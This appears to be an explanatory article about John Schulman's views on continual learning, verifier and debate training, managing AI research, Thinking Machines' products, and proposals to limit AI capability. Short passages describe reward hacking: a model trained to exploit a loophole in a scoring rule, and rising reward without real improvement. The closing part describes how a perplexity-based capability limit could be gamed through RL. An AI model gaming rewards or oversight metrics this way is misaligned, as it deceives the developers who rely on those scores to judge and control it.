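If a language model wrongly charges a hotel guest for the day of departure, it forgets the correction when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it as text or trains the model on it. A person would probably remember the complaint. Schulman and Cursor discussed the future of continual learning, according to daily.dev, but its summary does not give his forecast. Nair told Latent Space that future models might permanently store a bug or a user's mistake in their parameters after encountering it once. He thought the parameters had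 plenty of room, since they already hold what the model learned from trillions of tokens.

Cursor already does a limited version of this. It updates its code-completion model with RL every two hours. In the September panel, O'Neill described a five-hour cycle for Composer, in which Cursor tests each new version and discards it if it is no better.

A model's capacity may be less of a problem than interference. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates by fine-tuning, or by imitating a stronger model, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier. RL does less damage because it changes the parameters less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret* would predict this, since a few bits are enough to make a model count nights correctly but not to store a company's booking records.

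Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely on the same base eventually stops improving, which is why laboratories start again with a new one. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable" with a different training algorithm. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, but they have not yet demonstrated such agents at the scale of today's largest models.

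### Training models against each other

Schulman also discussed training a generator, which produces answers, together with a verifier that checks them. The generator learns to write answers that pass, while the verifier learns to catch those that shouldn't. As the generator's mistakes become subtler, the verifier gets harder examples to learn from, and a stricter verifier gives the generator more to correct.

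Games between models raise the difficulty in a similar way. A fixed set of tasks becomes useless once a model always succeeds, but an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time, however good both players become. A win or loss also gives the most information when the odds are even.

The theoretical argument Schulman alludes to comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in a proposal called debate. Suppose two models disagree about the total revenue from a million hotel bookings, and the judge has time to check only one booking. Each model divides the bookings into the same two halves and gives a subtotal for each. Because their totals differ, their subtotals for at least one half must differ too, and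 the models split that half again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single booking, which the judge can look up.

In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that would take the judge an impractically long time alone. The question must also break into parts the judge can check, which is easier for a question about hotel revenue than for one about the quality of a research plan.

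Neither method helps much if the models share a mistake. Suppose the generator and the verifier both come from a pretrained model that wrongly counts the day of departure as a night. The generator answers 49 nights, the verifier approves, and training makes both more confident. Two debaters with the same belief wouldn't challenge the answer either. The reward would keep rising, so a developer watching only the score would think the model was improving. Catching the error requires evidence from outside the two models, such as a stored answer, a program's output or a person's check against a calendar.

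Ross Taylor of General Reasoning told Interconnects that there were too few high-quality tests for research and real work. These are the areas where developers most need outside evidence. He thought reward models that produce written judgments were slightly overrated and that rubrics, or written marking schemes, deserved more attention. A rubric is less flexible than a trained verifier, but a person can read it and notice if it is wrong.

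### Schulman in September 2026

Nine months after the Cursor interview appeared, Schulman still saw judgment and self-checking as models' weak points. He told Patel that each new model amazes people, but after about a month of use they begin to find it stupid. Models could write far more code than a person, but this did not make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because work slowed wherever a model judged poorly or failed to check itself.

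The year's results support him on where the difficulty lies, but they also show how much models can achieve despite it. Progress was fastest where a computer can check the answer, above all in mathematics. This progress persuaded Patel to bring forward his forecast of superintelligence to 2030 or earlier (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The evaluation organisation METR found that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. These results count against the inference from Ord's arithmetic that RL would soon stop producing gains, although the arithmetic still describes what each attempt requires.

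In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel maintains that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He and Schulman both think AI research could speed up before anyone fully solves this, in Schulman's view because so much of the research consists of code and mathematics, which suit current models. Schulman expected researchers to become ten times as productive within two years, and AI to surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer in three or four. O'Neill expected both to take five to ten years. He said the tenfold gain would take that long because the bottleneck is his own ability to absorb results and decide which experiment to run next, a reason close to Schulman's complaint about judgment.

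## How to run a research organisation

Deciding which experiments deserve time and computing power is also the central problem in running a laboratory. OpenAI's way of deciding has changed a great deal since Schulman helped found the organisation.

### From small groups to a ranked list

Schulman remembers early OpenAI as "rag tag", almost like an academic group. One to three people would follow their own taste towards something that might become a paper or a blog post. Larger projects came later. TeamDay quotes him as saying that DeepMind "pioneered this way of working with AlphaGo", the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the quotation, this remark comes directly after the description of small groups, but he was almost certainly talking about the larger projects, since the AlphaGo paper had twenty authors. TeamDay seems to have dropped a sentence in between.

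By late 2025 the process was far more centralised. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The ranking guides how they divide computing power among a research staff of about 500.

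That is fewer than two people per project, within Schulman's range of one to three. The average is misleading because a frontier model takes up a large team, but it suggests that small groups survived at OpenAI. But they lost the freedom to start work without asking. In 2016 a researcher could often test an idea on modest hardware. Researchers now need chips that somebody else allocates, and Chen said people get very creative in trying to make backroom deals to get them.

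Chen does not think this has squeezed out exploration. He said exploratory work gets more computing power than training the models OpenAI releases, and he cited the company's early bet on reasoning models as an example of its willingness to back an unpopular idea. But OpenAI's leaders made that bet, which is different from letting each small group follow its own taste. Chen also said that some of his best researchers produce many bad ideas and then a phenomenal one just as he begins to doubt the researcher. Frequent rankings must be hard on these researchers unless whoever ranks them is unusually patient.

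He was also speaking as an executive whose company was competing hard for recruits, so he had good reason to make OpenAI sound adventurous. He said the company did not aim to catch up with other laboratories on benchmarks. Yet he and Pachocki had spent the previous six months strengthening its pretraining, and he was pleased that it could now compete with Google's Gemini 3.

### Two kinds of manager

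Schulman told Cursor that he had seen two very different kinds of manager succeed. One writes a lot of code, reads everything the team writes and gives detailed technical feedback. The other acts as a sounding board, gives career advice and lets people do their own thing.

TeamDay adds that hands-off management suits exploratory research and experienced people, while hands-on management suits execution and junior people. Schulman may have said something close to this, but the advice appears outside the quotation marks. In the quotation, he says only that both styles work "in different places".

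The advice sounds sensible, but it mixes up the type of work with the experience of the person doing it. Suppose a new hire has to reproduce a published RL method. The paper reports that a model's score rose from 30% to 50%, but the new hire's model reaches only 38%. Mistakes in RL code often do not stop the program. If the code matches some rewards to the wrong attempts, for example, the model still improves, but by less. A manager who reads the code might find the fault in an afternoon. A manager who acts only as a sounding board would hear that the method works less well than the paper claims, and might suggest trying something else.

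A manager with strong technical opinions, formed on methods that already work, could easily talk an experienced researcher out of an idea nobody has tried. The manager would probably help more by asking which small experiment would persuade the researcher to give up. If the score then stays at 30%, either the idea or the code could be at fault, and there is no published figure to compare it with. Somebody still needs to read the code, though it could be a colleague rather than the manager. The hands-off style therefore makes much more sense for choosing the direction of exploratory work than for checking it.

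Schulman was describing managers who succeeded, so his remark doesn't show how often each style fails. The hands-on style is also harder to scale. No one can read the code for 300 projects, so a large laboratory needs either many hands-on managers or a good deal of trust. Chen, who helps coach the American team for an international programming contest for school students, finds that contestants and researchers both have good and bad spells, and that part of the job is to keep a run of failures from discouraging them. A manager who acts as a sounding board can do that without reading any code.

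### Engineers, notebooks and AI assistants

According to daily.dev, Schulman also said that people in the field now tend to be stronger in engineering relative to research taste, the judgment of which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. Core Memory's interview with Chen suggests one reason. He said that a laboratory that ranks research above engineering has "already lost", because so much of building a large model is making small gains in speed and getting the arithmetic right. Khatri and colleagues got a gain from more precise arithmetic in one layer, which supports his point, and it would be hard to say whether that was research or engineering.

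The field is also easy to enter. Chen, a former trader, entered it by reproducing DeepMind's Atari-playing program, and he thinks three to six months on a project like that can take a newcomer to the frontier. That estimate may be optimistic for people without his mathematical background. Still, his experience suggests that reproducing known work, the task of the new hire above, is good training as well as a way to catch up.

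Cursor and Schulman discussed how laboratories review research internally, but neither summary includes his view or how he weighs internal sharing against publishing. Sharing too little can damage trust, as Chen found in trading. He said that traders' first instinct when they discovered something was to keep it from as many people as possible, and that colleagues at the same firm stopped trusting one another.

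Schulman has long recommended keeping a laboratory notebook. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, which he wrote for OpenAI's fellows in 2017, he advised making daily entries and reviewing them every week or two. He told Cursor that a notebook is probably even more useful now, because a researcher can paste it into a language model and ask for feedback. The notebook gives the model a record of failed experiments and abandoned settings, which rarely appear in papers.

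Schulman said that when he has an idea, he sends a batch of questions to GPT-5 Pro, at the time OpenAI's strongest public model, and has it search the literature. Sometimes he writes a paragraph or two and asks the model to flesh it out. He also uses Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The literature search can reveal early on that somebody has already tried the idea. Asking a model to develop a paragraph is riskier because it can make a weak idea look finished, and Schulman has warned that people are inclined to prefer polished answers.

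In all of these uses, the researcher reads the result and decides what to do next. A year later, OpenAI was measuring how much work its agents could finish alone. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

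Delegating a task can save time even if it fails more than half the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours to do and half an hour to check, and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves about 11 minutes per task on average. At 46% it saves about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating would lose time at either rate. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly a person can recognise bad work.

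OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The Information had earlier quoted Chen predicting that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the company spends on hiring them. If agents keep improving at routine engineering, research taste may become the scarcer skill again. But the 25% figure for serving code suggests that good engineers will be in demand for a while.

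### Catching up and exploring at Thinking Machines

According to TeamDay's summary of what Schulman said about Thinking Machines, a new laboratory has to reproduce what its rivals already know while also developing a culture of exploration, which is hard to add later. Doing both is difficult. Without a strong model of its own, a laboratory cannot test ideas that only work on strong models. But if it spends two years hiring and rewarding people who are good at reproducing known methods, few of its staff may want to do anything else.

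Some of the knowledge a research organisation needs is hard to get from papers. Antoine Buteau reports Schulman's view that post-training depends partly on tacit knowledge, which researchers build through long practice. Schulman also thinks that rivals can copy much of a model's behaviour by training on its answers, so an early lead is hard to protect. Copying can help a laboratory that is behind catch up, but its staff won't learn from this how to produce the next advance.

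The company's first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. It is a fine-tuning service for researchers who want to control the training method without managing the chips. Suppose a hotel chain wants a model to work out its bills. The chain's programmer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer. The program sends a booking to Tinker and requests sixteen answers, which Tinker generates on its own hardware. The program then marks the answers, computes the advantages and sends them back. Tinker calculates how the model's parameters should change, and updates them when the program sends the command.

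Thinking Machines sells Tinker, which handles much of the engineering of training a model. It spreads the work over many chips, recovers when one fails, and keeps costs down by training a small LoRA add-on instead of the whole model. The customer still needs the research taste to choose the base model, training data, scoring rule and algorithm, and to judge whether the result is any good. If the scoring rule has a loophole, Tinker will train the model to exploit it.

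The forecasting company Mantic has used Tinker since its launch. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful automated forecasters have paired an off-the-shelf language model with a system that gathers relevant information. Mantic wanted to see whether a model trained specifically for forecasting would do better. Tinker is meant for projects like this, where the customer knows a lot about one task and doesn't want to run a cluster.

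#### The models

The company released its first model trained from scratch in July 2026, about seventeen months after its public launch. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, some 35 times as many as GPT-3. In 2018, a few people with hindsight might have matched the first ChatGPT, but catching up in 2026 takes far more compute.

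Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not the strongest model available. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) also presents it as a model for firms to fine-tune, and anyone can download its weights (the trained parameters). On a leaderboard where people compare web applications without knowing which model made them, Inkling scored 1257, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76 points behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Inkling's application to Sonnet 5's about 39% of the time. This is respectable for a first model, although the company chose which leaderboards to show.

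Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab introduced a smaller model that performs comparably at about a quarter of the size, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). In November, the company announced a second generation in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) and credited its gains to more efficient pretraining and a single large RL run, among other things. It planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety testing.

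Most of this work is catching up. The company's more exploratory work is on what it calls interaction models, which handle live conversation, including interruptions and gestures, within the model itself. The company describes them as a long-term bet.

#### The July 2026 statement

Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) gives the reasoning behind both the bet and the product. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge is local, changes constantly and is often hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows things about the shop that no planner could collect. The company concludes that people should be able to adapt AI to their own work and keep correcting it. It accepts that AI can advance rapidly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden.

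The argument is in tension with Schulman's forecast to Patel in September 2026 that AI would soon surpass the best human experts at computer work. The two views are compatible if people still have to decide what the work is for, as Schulman thinks they do. But a shopkeeper's local knowledge would be worth less if an AI system could learn it by watching the shop for a month.

Hayek's reasoning also applies to laboratories. Chen and Pachocki's spreadsheet is a form of central planning, but the people working on each of the 300 projects know the most about that project. Early OpenAI left such decisions to them. This was workable because a failed project wasted only a few people's time and little computing power.

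#### The departures

Thinking Machines has also lost several of its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, before the Cursor interview appeared. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI. If post-training depends on tacit knowledge, these losses hurt a small laboratory more than they would a large one.

The departures are still weak evidence against Schulman's ideas about management, because larger rivals were offering researchers enormous sums. Chen says Meta approached half of his direct reports. The models are not much better as evidence in Schulman's favour, since they show that the company could reproduce its rivals' main methods despite the departures. Work like the interaction models will help show whether it has also built an exploratory culture, but finding out could easily take more than a year.

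### Timelines and coordination

Schulman has made several forecasts about when AI will match people, each with a different test. In 2022, according to Antoine Buteau, he predicted that AI might outperform humans at most existing jobs within about five years, or by about 2027. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024, he guessed that AI might replace him in his own job in five years, or 2029. He stressed the uncertainty in the Cursor interview. His September 2026 forecast, which covers all computer work, points to 2029 or 2030. His expectations have been fairly steady since 2024, even though the latest test is much harder than replacing one researcher.

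Patel also asked Schulman in 2024 what laboratories should do if artificial general intelligence, or AGI, arrived much sooner than expected. Schulman said they might need to slow down training and deployment until they were confident they could handle it safely. The leading companies would have to agree on limits, because otherwise each would be under pressure to keep going. He hoped this would not be necessary, because if everyone stopped releasing models, capabilities would build up out of public view. He preferred a series of small releases in which safety kept pace with each improvement.

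The safeguards Schulman favours are also a reason coordination is hard. According to Buteau, Schulman has proposed that AI systems should need informed human approval before taking consequential actions, and has acknowledged that this would slow them down and forgo some benefits. A company that adopted the rule alone would face these drawbacks while its competitors would not. In the Cursor interview, he again discussed how difficult it would be for the major laboratories to coordinate.

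Eleven months later, OpenAI proposed something much like the gradual approach Schulman had hoped for. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Schulman did not say in his 2024 remarks how to measure such a limit. OpenAI suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, and better models score lower.

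Anthropic responded within a week with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. This was more cooperation than Schulman's doubts might have suggested. But Kaplan argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, and that using it as a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning (RL). RL can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could stop improving its pretraining, put the computing power into RL, and keep building more capable models without its perplexity improving.
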